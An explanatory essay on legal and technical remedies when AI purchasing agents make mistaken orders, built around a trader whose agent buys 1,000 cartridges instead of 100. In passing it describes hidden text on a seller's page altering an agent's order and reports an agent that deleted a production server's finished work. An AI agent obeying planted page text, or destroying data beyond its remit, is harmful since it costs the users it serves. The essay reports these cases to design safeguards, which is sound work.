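Developers can build reversal into a token or a payment from the start. In *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022) proposed tokens that would give a sender about four days after a transfer to ask for them back. The sender would submit evidence and a deposit to a panel of judges, perhaps 12 people drawn at random from a larger pool. The judges would decide within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens, then hear both sides, which could take months. If the sender won, the token's program would return the tokens.

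The freeze would follow the tokens. Suppose a thief takes 100, keeps 50 and sends 25 to each of two other people. The program would freeze the thief's 50 and, if the others still had theirs, 25 in each of their wallets. If either of them is an honest seller, Article 12 might let that seller keep the tokens, although someone who accepts a token with an advertised four-day dispute period has reason to expect that they could lose it during that period.

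Kaili Wang, who co-wrote the proposal, later worked on a simpler system at Circle, the *Refund Protocol* (2025). The buyer pays into a smart contract (a program that runs automatically on the blockchain), which holds the money for a fixed period. During that time, the seller can refund the buyer, or an arbiter can order a refund. The arbiter can send the money only to the seller or to an address the buyer chose when she paid. After the period ends, the seller can withdraw the money without anyone's approval.

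If the trader's agent had paid this way, she could report the error when the 1,000 cartridges arrived and ask the arbiter for a refund. The refund functions in Circle's published code return the whole payment, so she would get back $50,000 and have to pay again for the 100 cartridges she wants. The code doesn't require her to return the other 900. A sensible arbiter would wait until the seller had them before issuing the refund, and would also need a rule for whether an agent's extra zero justifies one.

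Circle has since considered going further. Its president, Heath Tarbert, told the Financial Times that "provided all the parties agree, there could be some degree of reversibility for fraud". Unlock Blockchain's *Stablecoins & Payments* explains that Circle's own blockchain, Arc, would not roll back transfers. Any refund would be a second payment in the other direction, as with a credit card.

### Does reversal spoil what sellers like about crypto?

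Many sellers accept cryptocurrency because a buyer cannot take the goods and then take back the money. Wang and colleagues criticize an earlier design that let the sender recall a payment for 30 days, because a customer could receive a service and reverse the payment on day 28. Their own design requires evidence, and the sender loses a deposit if the judges reject the freeze. Circle's protocol is vulnerable to a dishonest arbiter, which could buy boots from a seller, keep them and approve its own refund.

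Honest sellers also have to wait for their money. Tokens that may be taken back within four days are not much use to a seller that needs to pay its own supplier today. *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) suggests a 24-hour reversal period. It would also let sellers swap their reversible tokens for final ones at a discount, and investors would take on the risk of a reversal. If there were a 40% chance of losing the tokens, the seller might get 60 cents on the dollar, but for a routine payment it should get nearly the full amount. Circle's arbiter can likewise release money early for a fee, if the seller agrees.

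These answers work fairly well for the cartridge order, because the seller can leave the boxes in the warehouse for a day or pay a small fee and ship at once, but they work badly for most of what agents buy through x402. A website that sells data delivers it immediately, so a refund would leave the buyer with both the data and the money, and a 32-cent dispute is too small for a panel of 12 judges to hear. A spending cap would help those buyers more than a right to dispute each payment.

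### Europe's rule on stopping smart contracts

The European Union's Data Act already requires a way to stop some automated contracts. Article 36, which has applied since September 2025, covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the requirements include access controls, record-keeping and a mechanism for safe termination or interruption. The rule would not cover a payment for printer cartridges. Where it does apply, the mechanism does not reverse payments already made. If a faulty smart contract has made three of ten payments for a set of data, the mechanism can prevent only the other seven.

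Even this limited rule may be repealed, because the European Commission wants to delete Article 36 in its Digital Omnibus package. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) quotes the Commission's reasons, including that a stopping mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains "built on immutable ledgers". Brando Benifei, who drafted the opinion, wants to keep the rule because without it automated data-sharing could lose basic safeguards. His argument is stronger where a developer can include a stop function before launching the contract, since using it doesn't change past records. The Commission's complaint that nobody has defined terms like "robustness" is a reason to write clearer standards.

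The committee had not adopted Benifei's draft when it appeared in June. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Article 36 remains law in the meantime.

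## Who bears the loss if the transaction stands?

In version 3, the sole trader asked for 100 cartridges, but her agent ordered 1,000 and she paid $50,000. Suppose the seller is innocent and the trader has no ground for rescission. If she keeps 100 cartridges and sells the other 900 for $30 each, she ends up $18,000 worse off than if the agent had done what she asked. The agent provider is the obvious company to ask for that money.

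According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), American law is fairly clear about how users and their banks share losses, but it has no settled rule for how users and agent providers share them. Because the statutes don't resolve this, courts will have to decide case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

### Suing the agent provider

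The trader's simplest claim is for breach of contract. She can argue that the provider promised her an agent that follows instructions, or at least promised to take reasonable care in supplying one. The provider would struggle to defend an order for ten times the right quantity on either basis. She would have to try to sell the spare cartridges first, because she cannot claim for a loss she could reasonably have avoided.

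Vaguer complaints are harder to win. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching everything the user specified, but with a one-hour connection in which she must clear customs and recheck her bags. She never said she wanted to be able to catch the second plane, but a court would probably find that too obvious to need saying. It might not say the same about wanting a hotel on a quiet street.

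The provider's terms may be a bigger obstacle than the facts. Providers often disclaim responsibility for purchases, and Robinhood makes users accept all the risk of their agents' orders. Software companies commonly cap their liability at what the customer paid them over the past year. If the trader pays $20 a month and her contract has such a cap, she can recover at most $240 of her $18,000. The terms may also exclude "consequential" losses, those that follow only indirectly from the breach. The provider would argue that her bad bargain with the seller is a consequential loss. She could reply that a bad purchase is the most direct harm a purchasing agent can do.

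American courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses unless they are unconscionable. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 would let the trader challenge a cap in the provider's standard terms as unreasonable. A $240 cap looks vulnerable under that test because the product is designed to spend thousands, though the provider could point to the product's low price.

She might try to get around the contract by suing for negligence or product liability. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarizes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's view that claimants could allege a defective design, missing safeguards or a failure to warn. But these claims mostly cover injury and property damage, and an agent that orders too many cartridges causes neither. Under the American economic loss rule, a person generally cannot sue in negligence or product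 liability for a purely financial loss, particularly against a company with which she has a contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product but does not cover purely financial losses either.

A more promising argument is that the provider is the trader's representative, since the company that runs a program can consent to act for her even though the program cannot. A representative who disobeys instructions is liable to the principal for the resulting loss, and the economic loss rule does not usually block that claim. A case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, is a partial precedent. As PYMNTS recounts, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it. However, that case was about discrimination,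 and the court was deciding only whether the claims could continue. A provider will also argue that it supplies software and never agreed to act for anyone, though this will be less convincing the more it advertises an assistant that "shops for you".

Some members of Congress want to make AI companies easier to sue. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill making technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft to help people harmed by AI systems sue developers. Hawley's bill targets hacking, which is very different from a mistaken order for printer supplies.

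### Each company has part of the evidence

Any claim for the loss needs proof. In Luitel's example, an agent bought a shirt after its user told it only to find one. Luitel explains how the store could allow the purchase without doing anything wrong. The user may have connected the agent to her store account weeks earlier, which gave it an access token that works like a key and still permits checkout. The store receives the valid token but not the instruction, which stays with the agent provider.

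To win against the provider, the user must show what she asked for and what the agent did, and the provider probably has both records. To rescind the purchase, she needs the same record of her instruction to prove that she was mistaken, and the store's records to show what it knew. She may struggle even to match these records because, as Luitel points out, the store may know which company runs the agent but not which agent it dealt with, and the payment service may list her under another name or number. Asking the agent why it made the purchase won't help much, since an explanation that a language model writes afterward may not reflect the actual cause.

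The cartridge trader could also lose twice on the same evidence. Suppose she sues the seller first. The court accepts that her agent malfunctioned, but lets the seller keep the money because the seller had no reason to suspect an error. She then takes the provider to arbitration, as its terms require, and the arbitrator decides that she must have asked for 1,000. The court's finding does not bind the provider, because the provider took no part in the court case.

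### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to create better evidence. In the version launched in September 2025, digitally signed records called mandates contain the user's approval. An intent mandate sets out what the agent may buy while the user is away, including limits such as a maximum price. If the user is present, a cart mandate records the exact items and total they approve. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved. The signatures let other companies check who approved a mandate and whether anyone has altered it.

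If the trader in version 3 signed an intent mandate for 100 cartridges at up to $5,000, she can prove that the agent went beyond it. That proof is most of what she needs against the provider, and it also helps her against the seller if the seller received the mandate before shipping the cartridges.

In version 2 the mandate would hurt her. She typed 1,000 by mistake, so she also signed for 1,000, and nothing records what she intended. The same could happen if the provider's software misread "100" while preparing the mandate and she approved it without looking. For this second problem, Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), a reprint of Luitel's article, suggests that the provider keep the user's original words as well as the structured limits she approved, so that an investigator can compare the two.

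In versions 4 and 5, where hidden text changed the quantity, a mandate for 100 shows that something went wrong but not why. The trader would need a copy of the page as her agent read it, because the text may be gone by the time she complains. A good log would save this copy automatically. Without it, she may be unable to tell whether the seller was dishonest or the agent was faulty, and could sue the wrong party.

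Signatures are least useful when the instruction was vague. IETF's *ADRP* (2026), an individual's proposal for handling disputes between agents, separates two kinds of disagreement. Software can use signed records to settle the first kind, such as whether an order exceeded a $5,000 limit. The second kind is about whether the purchase was what the user wanted. If the trader asked for "good cartridges at a sensible price", checking a signature can't settle whether the purchase met that request. Under the proposal, the parties would write their criteria in advance in a form that software can read, and the dispute would go to arbitration if the criteria were missing or incomplete.

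Stuff notes that AP2 also does not specify how long each company must keep its records or how a user can get them later. According to Goodwin, Visa's rules go somewhat further by requiring agent payment providers to register, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match it and preserve the transaction details. A provider that follows these rules can probably avoid Visa's fines, but its customers can still sue it.

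The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is working on how agents can prove their authority. Its February 2026 draft paper proposes starting with agents that operate inside a single organization. Shopping agents, which deal with other companies' systems, would come later.

### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced on July 21, 2026, would require better records, though it was written mainly to promote competition. It would also require large platforms to give access to users' agents, which they can often block now. PYMNTS reports that in March a federal court blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts, which the customers had permitted but Amazon had not.

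Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on June 29. The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so it would help the trader only if she bought her cartridges through a very large marketplace. It calls a qualifying agent a "custodial user agent". The user must expressly authorize the agent, within documented limits, and must be able to revoke that authority easily. The agent must keep real-time records of what it does and give them to the user on request. These records would solve much of the trader's problem in getting evidence from her provider, though she would still need the seller's records.

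The draft also requires an agent to act with ordinary care and forbids it from managing purchases in a way "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". Providers could not remove these duties through their terms of service. An order for 1,000 cartridges instead of 100 would breach them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes similar duties in the bill Warner introduced.

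But the draft gives the trader no right to sue over a breach or reverse a purchase. She could complain to the FTC, which would enforce the Act. A breach would count as a violation of an FTC rule, and under existing law courts can order companies that violate such rules to refund money, pay damages or rescind contracts. A court could in principle order the provider to pay the trader her $18,000, but it could not make an innocent seller return the price, because the seller has violated no rule. The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case, and the draft holds a provider responsible for its agents' breaches only if they form a pattern or the provider failed to take reasonable measures against them.

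Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the bill does not address when an agent binds its user or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share losses. The bill leaves part of this to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals to prevent harm from agents' actions due to "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group's task covers harm to businesses and the government but does not mention consumers.

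The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) has not advanced far. Warner is its only sponsor, and it has been referred to the Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### A procedure that includes everyone

McCormack and Hoffman expect courts to apply old doctrines to agents at great cost, and they do not want to leave the problem to lawsuits. According to AAA-ICDR, they think the companies building these markets should design the legal arrangements themselves, together with the institutions that support them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) lists the reasons they discussed on its podcast. It may be difficult to prove what an agent agreed to. One software error can repeat across thousands or millions of purchases and lead to class actions. Some payments, such as those in stablecoins,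 are irreversible, which makes arbitration and similar procedures more important.

McCormack has also promoted the Legal Context Protocol, which would attach legal terms to agents' transactions in a form both sides can find and verify. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* (2026) counted more than twenty protocols for agent commerce as of March 2026 and found that none dealt with transactions that go wrong.

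McCormack runs an arbitration body, so she has an interest in this solution, but there is still a good case for it. If the trader, the seller and the provider all agreed to the same procedure before the purchase, one arbitrator could collect all three sets of records and decide who pays. The trader would no longer risk losing two cases on contradictory findings. A quick decision would also let the parties return the cartridges while they still had value.

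It is less clear whether the trader has agreed to arbitration. If her agent accepted the arbitration clause at checkout, a dispute about whether the agent could bind her might go to the arbitrator. It would be safer to have her accept the procedure herself when she signs up for the agent. Arbitration is usually private, so it would produce few of the public decisions that other users and sellers need. Arbitration clauses also often bar class actions. If a faulty update makes an agent overpay by $2 on each of a million purchases, hardly anyone will bring an individual case to recover $2.

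### Who could have prevented the error most cheaply?

None of these procedures determines who ought to pay. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That person then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

Here is how version 3 could work, with invented numbers. Suppose one order in 10,000 goes wrong and costs the trader $18,000, an average of $1.80 per order. The provider could have a separate program compare each order with the trader's instruction for a cent per order. The trader could read each order herself, which takes a minute of her time, worth perhaps 50 cents. The seller could telephone every buyer for $5 per call, which is more than the errors cost. If all three precautions work equally well, the provider's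 check is the least expensive, so the provider should make it and bear the loss when it fails to.

Unlike the others, the provider can also see how often its agents make errors across all its users, and one improvement helps everybody. The trader sees only her own orders, and she bought the agent so she wouldn't have to read them.

She can still do some things more easily than the provider. Only she knows whether she meant to type 100, so she should normally bear the loss in version 2. She can also set a spending limit, which might take two minutes and would have stopped the $50,000 order. But the provider could prompt her to set one when she signs up, and it is reasonable to blame her for not having a limit only if the provider did so.

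Sellers have the best claim to be spared the loss when they receive an order that looks ordinary. Making them pay could also lead them to turn agents away. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) warns that merchants who cannot prove that a user authorized a purchase are likely to block agents with their existing fraud controls. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that pass the risk to the agent platform, Goodwin observes, but small ones usually can't. A rule that makes sellers bear the loss would therefore fall on small sellers in practice.

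The seller's position changes if its own software should have caught the problem, for example because the trader has ordered 100 cartridges every year. In version 4, the seller could have avoided the whole loss at no cost by not planting the text. Version 5 is a closer case. The seller can scan its customer reviews once and protect every agent that visits, while each provider has to protect its agents against hidden text on millions of pages. But a provider that compares the final order with the user's original instruction would catch the extra zero whatever the text said, and would catch it in version 3 too. That favors making the provider pay, with a claim against a seller who ignored warnings about the review. When the seller's own sales agent makes the mistake, the seller is in the provider's position or close to it. Hinojosa argues that businesses using chatbots should carry the risk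 because they will then invest in oversight.

The main objection to making providers pay is the cost. At $1.80 an order, four orders a month would add $7.20 to a $20 subscription, and people who buy $30 shirts would subsidize people who buy $5,000 of cartridges. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not careless, could discourage the use of agents if companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. That argument concerns companies that deploy agents, but it also applies to providers. A provider could charge more for large orders or require the user's approval for them. Either would improve on the present arrangement, in which a user may not learn that she carries the risk until something goes wrong.

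A narrower rule would answer more of the objection. The provider would pay, up to a limit it states clearly at sign-up, when its agent departs from an instruction the user recorded before the purchase. Users would bear the losses from vague instructions and their own typing errors. Warner's draft treats a user who runs an open-source agent on her own computer, with no company behind it, as her own provider, so under this rule she would have nobody else to claim from.

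## What can technical reversal do that the law cannot?

Rescission, refunds and claims against the provider all come after something has gone wrong, and most depend on the cause. A $6,000 spending limit would have blocked the sole trader's $50,000 cartridge order whether she mistyped her instruction, the agent added a zero, or hidden text changed the quantity. Software can also cancel an order while the goods are still in the warehouse. But it can reverse only what it controls, and an agent's purchases quickly come under other people's control.

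### What software can undo, and until when

A system can undo some actions directly, such as a file edit if it has kept the old version, or an order it has not yet sent. Others need a compensating action, a later act that cancels their effect, such as returning goods for a refund. Nothing can reverse the disclosure of a trade secret or the use of an hour of computing time.

The cartridge order can pass through all three stages. While it waits in the agent's queue, the agent provider can delete it. Once the seller has shipped the boxes, the trader needs a return and a refund. Once she has printed with a cartridge, she can only pay for it.

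In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state. The person undoing the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The cartridge order fails the last two conditions as soon as it reaches the seller.

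It is hard to tell in advance which actions meet these conditions. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use, on a five-step scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 of the others put the tool in a more serious class. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. A company that relied on overly optimistic labels might let its agents take irreversible actions on their own.

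### Stopping an order before it takes effect

A spending limit is the simplest control. The card issuer or payment service refuses any payment above a set amount, so the limit holds even if the agent is following instructions hidden in text it has read. The limit should also apply to the daily total, or a faulty agent could place ten orders for $5,000 each. It will not stop an order for 100 cartridges of the wrong type if the price is within the limit.

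Another option is to let the agent buy freely up to, say, $500 and require the user's approval above that. This works only if the user reads what she approves, and she is less likely to do so when requests are frequent. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval rule to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. The rule required approval for anything the user could not simply restore, and for some actions that might leak data. It would have produced 1,904 requests, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without one. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a pre-approved budget for actions that a known further step can correct at limited cost. For example, the trader might let her agent risk $50 a month in cancellation fees without asking.

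Card payments already have a built-in delay that sellers can use, called authorization and capture:

1. The agent places the order, and the seller asks the card issuer to authorize $50,000.
2. The issuer reserves that much of the trader's credit but pays nothing yet.
3. While the seller prepares the order, the trader can report a mistake, and the seller can cancel the authorization.
4. When the seller ships, it captures the payment, which means that it claims the money.

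Hotels and gas stations use this method because they don't know the final bill in advance. A seller can generally capture less than the authorized amount. If the trader reports the extra zero in time, the seller can ship the 100 cartridges she wanted and capture $5,000, whereas rescission would cancel the whole order. But authorizations often expire after about a week, so they don't suit goods that take a month to deliver.

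With delayed settlement, the parties make the deal now and pay later, as with an invoice due in 30 days. The trader keeps her money while they discuss the error, which puts her in a better bargaining position. But she still owes the price if the contract stands.

Escrow puts a neutral company between the two sides. The trader pays the escrow company, which tells the seller to ship. She then has a few days to inspect the goods. If she accepts them, the company pays the seller, and if she properly rejects them, it refunds her once the seller has them back. She can usually reject goods only if they don't match the order, and 1,000 cartridges match an order for 1,000. Escrow would therefore help her only if its terms also allowed a refund when the order differed from her recorded instruction.

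### How much is a day's delay worth?

Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders of $200 each and 1% of them are wrong. That is ten orders, worth $2,000 in total. If returns and refunds recover 40% of the value, the user loses $1,200.

Now suppose the provider holds each order for a day before sending it, and the user or a checking program catches 70% of the errors in that time. Errors worth $600 still get through, and refunds again recover 40% of that, so the user loses $360. The hold saves her $840, or 84 cents an order, and is worth having if the delay costs her less than that on average.

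The saving per order is the error rate, times the order's value, times the share of that value she would fail to recover, times the share of errors the hold catches:

0.01 × $200 × 0.6 × 0.7 = $0.84

If agents improve and only one order in 1,000 is wrong, the saving drops to 8.4 cents. If generous return policies let her recover 90% of the value without a hold, the saving is 14 cents. A hold is therefore most valuable for purchases that are hard to return. But a day's delay is expensive for many of those purchases, such as flights and concert tickets.

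A provider can improve the result by holding only orders that look unusual. If it holds 100 of the 1,000 orders, and those 100 include the seven errors it would have caught, it still saves $840, and the hold is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than $8.40 per held order. The 70% is the most doubtful of these figures, because a hold catches an error only if someone checks the order during the day. Otherwise, the user gets the same wrong goods a day later.

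A hold also moves risk from one person to another. If the provider waits before sending the order, the user bears the risk that the price will rise or the goods will sell out. If the seller accepts the order at once but lets the buyer cancel within a day, the seller has to reserve 1,000 cartridges for that day. If the price falls from $50 to $45 that afternoon, the buyer can cancel and reorder, which costs the seller $5,000. The seller could protect itself by allowing cancellation only when the order departs from a signed mandate, or by charging for the right to cancel.

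### Pairing each step with a way back

Many tasks involve several purchases or messages, and the agent may discover an error halfway through. For short tasks, databases have a standard way to undo the completed steps. If a transfer between two accounts fails partway, the database restores both balances. To do this safely, it generally has to lock the records until the transfer is complete, which is impractical for a job that takes hours or involves several companies.

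In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called a saga, which breaks a long job into small steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If an agent books a flight and then a hotel but cannot find a rental car, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backward because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

GoEX, a system for running AI agents' actions, was an early attempt to make those actions reversible. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check a proposed action. Their system would therefore let the agent act, show the user the result and let her undo it. For instance, it might save a copy of an e-mail before deleting the original. For actions that cannot be undone, they proposed "damage confinement", such as letting an agent read e-mail but not send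 it.

Later work focuses on which actions to reverse and in what order. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of agents and tracks which steps depend on which. STRATUS, as described in *POLAR* (2026), has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and can reverse them.

Relying on a language model to organize its own recovery has risks, since the model may have caused the problem. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give most of the job to ordinary code. Their program logs everything the agent does. When a step fails, it tries again, looks for an alternative and, if that fails too, runs the paired cancellations in reverse. On simulated airline customer-service tasks, an agent with RAC succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 82% without it. (An agent could also succeed by properly declining a task.)

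In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and an ordinary agent in none. When Perera and colleagues switched to a stronger reasoning model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and newer models may do better, but a business should not assume that its agent can reliably cancel two bookings.

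Agents can also undo too much. In a scheduling test with no time or cost limits, SagaLLM carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it gave up. If each had been a hotel cancellation with a $20 fee, the fees would have totaled about $680,000. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the original design might behave better.

A more basic weakness is that when RAC cannot find a paired cancellation for an action, it assumes the action had no side effects. That assumption is right for looking up a price but wrong for sending an e-mail.

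Atomix, another research system, leaves such actions until last (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, *Atomix*, 2026). In the paper's example, an agent books a trip and e-mails a confirmation. The flight is refundable and the hotel charges a cancellation fee, but nobody can unsend the e-mail. Atomix makes the bookings immediately and holds the e-mail until the whole job is ready to become final.

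They tested this on 500 messages that should not have gone out because the job behind them had failed or become invalid. A saga-style system sent 400 of them, while Atomix sent none and still delivered all 500 valid messages in a parallel test. But when they deliberately mislabeled the messages as reversible, 300 of the 500 invalid ones went out. The method therefore depends on correct labels, and Waghmare and Sufi's review shows how uncertain those can be. It also cannot guarantee that a job ending in two irreversible actions, such as payments to two suppliers, will complete both or neither, because the first may succeed before the second fails.

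### Restoring a copy

Technical reversal is fastest when one system controls everything the agent has changed. In *Cordon* (2026), restoring the files in an agent's workspace took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. No court could act that quickly, but this kind of reversal works only if someone has kept a copy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, erasing months of work. A recent backup out of the agent's reach could restore the edit, whereas a court could only award damages for its loss.

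Restoring an earlier copy can erase changes made since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and then somebody else worked on it. Restoring the version from before the agent's edit erased the later work every time. A program that merged the versions could save that work if the two edits were in different paragraphs, but if they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged. The trader would have a similar problem if she restored Monday's copy of her accounts to remove the cartridge order and lost the record of Tuesday's sales.

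Reversal gets harder when an agent uses several systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that one task may change files, a database and a web service, each with its own way of keeping old versions, or none. If several agents share those systems, undoing one agent's work must not undo another's.

An agent's memory can easily be restored to an earlier point, but this does not undo the agent's actions in the outside world. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a payment through a simulated bank, then restored the agent to a point before the payment. The bank still had the first payment on its books, but the agent no longer had any record of it and paid again in all ten trials. Without the restoration, it never paid twice.

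Agents also pay twice when a confirmation gets lost. The bank completes the payment, but its reply never arrives, so the agent cannot tell whether to try again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested this with simulated business tasks. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of the tasks under normal conditions. When a confirmation went missing and the agents simply retried, they recovered in only 21% of the cases they could otherwise handle, and 58% of all runs repeated an action.

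The most effective fix was to have the servers recognize repeated requests and ignore them, which raised recovery to 97%. Banks and stores can do this by recording a reference number for each request, provided that a retry carries the same number as the original. Because this prevents a double payment rather than reversing it, no one needs to claim restitution.

Few agent systems can reverse anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27. Reversing outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer.

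### Exchanges and Knight Capital

Stock exchanges can reverse a trade even if one side objects, because their members agree to the rules in advance. American exchanges may cancel "clearly erroneous" trades. The main test is how far the price was from a reference price, such as the price of the last ordinary trade. In 2012 a member generally had 30 minutes to ask for a review. For an error in a single stock, the price usually had to be off by 3% to 10%, with the smallest percentage for the most expensive shares. If an event affected 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30%.

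On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital started using new software but had failed to install it on one of eight servers. Old code on that server sent out far too many orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, later found that while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

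The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Most of the faulty trades stood, and Knight lost more than $460 million. It needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a rival the following year. The trades were not due to settle for three business days, but Knight could not back out because they were already binding.

This was harsh on Knight, but there was a good reason for it. Many of Knight's buyers would have resold the shares or made other trades that depended on them. With a fixed price threshold, they can quickly tell which trades will stand, without an inquiry into who made a mistake or what anyone knew. Those questions took more than two years to litigate in *Quoine*, the Singapore cryptocurrency case.

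A marketplace for AI agents could adopt a similar rule, but the exchanges' version, which tests price, would not help the cartridge trader, because she ordered ten times too many cartridges at the normal price. The marketplace would need to test quantity instead. It might cancel any order more than five times the buyer's previous largest, if she reports it within two hours and the goods have not shipped. A new customer would have no previous order to compare, so she would need a spending limit or a hold.

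### Giving a cancellation legal effect

Deleting an order from a database does not end a contract. If the trader's agent removes the 1,000 cartridges from her purchasing records, the seller still has the order and can demand $50,000. Likewise, the agent in the Davos case that Yao analyzes could have deleted its own messages, but the businessman would still have had its promise.

Being able to reverse a transaction does not give a party the right to do so. Quoine broke its agreement with B2C2 when it took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. A seller that cancels an accepted order because its own agent set the price too low may also be breaking a contract, even if its software allows the cancellation.

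A compensating action is usually a request to somebody else. When an agent calls a store's cancellation function, the store can refuse, charge a fee or take a week to respond. A saga that pairs "buy" with "refund" works only if the seller has agreed to give refunds.

The parties can solve much of this in their contract. For example, the seller's terms can delay acceptance of an agent's order until a 24-hour hold ends, so that the trader can usually withdraw before then without proving a mistake. But the seller's system has to follow the same rule. If it sends an automatic "order accepted" message after ten seconds, a court may find that the contract began then.

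The other way is for the seller to accept immediately but give the buyer a right to cancel. This is better for scarce goods, because the seller cannot sell them to someone else or raise the price in the meantime. A suitable clause might be: "The buyer may reduce or cancel an order placed by software until 5 p.m. on the next business day. The seller will not ship the goods or capture payment before then." The right to reduce the order would let the trader keep the 100 cartridges she wanted. The clause should also specify where to send the notice, because a cancellation that reaches the wrong system may not count.

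The trader's own agent could send the notice. Under Article 5 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, an automated action does not lose its legal effect solely because no human reviewed it, and the Model Law's guide applies this to exercising contractual rights and agreed remedies. A checking program could therefore detect the extra zero and cancel the order while the trader slept. American contract law generally lets businesses agree on terms like these even without the Model Law.

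Such a clause binds only the people who agreed to it. The trader's contract with the seller does not require her bank to return a wire, and it may not help her recover goods from a later buyer. A marketplace can do more if its sellers, buyers and payment companies all accept the same rules, as the members of an exchange do. Even then, the rules need to hold back actions that nobody can reverse. For example, if the trader's agent is about to tell a customer the lowest price she would accept, the rules should keep the message in the outbox until she has read it, because canceling it the next day would not make the customer forget the price.
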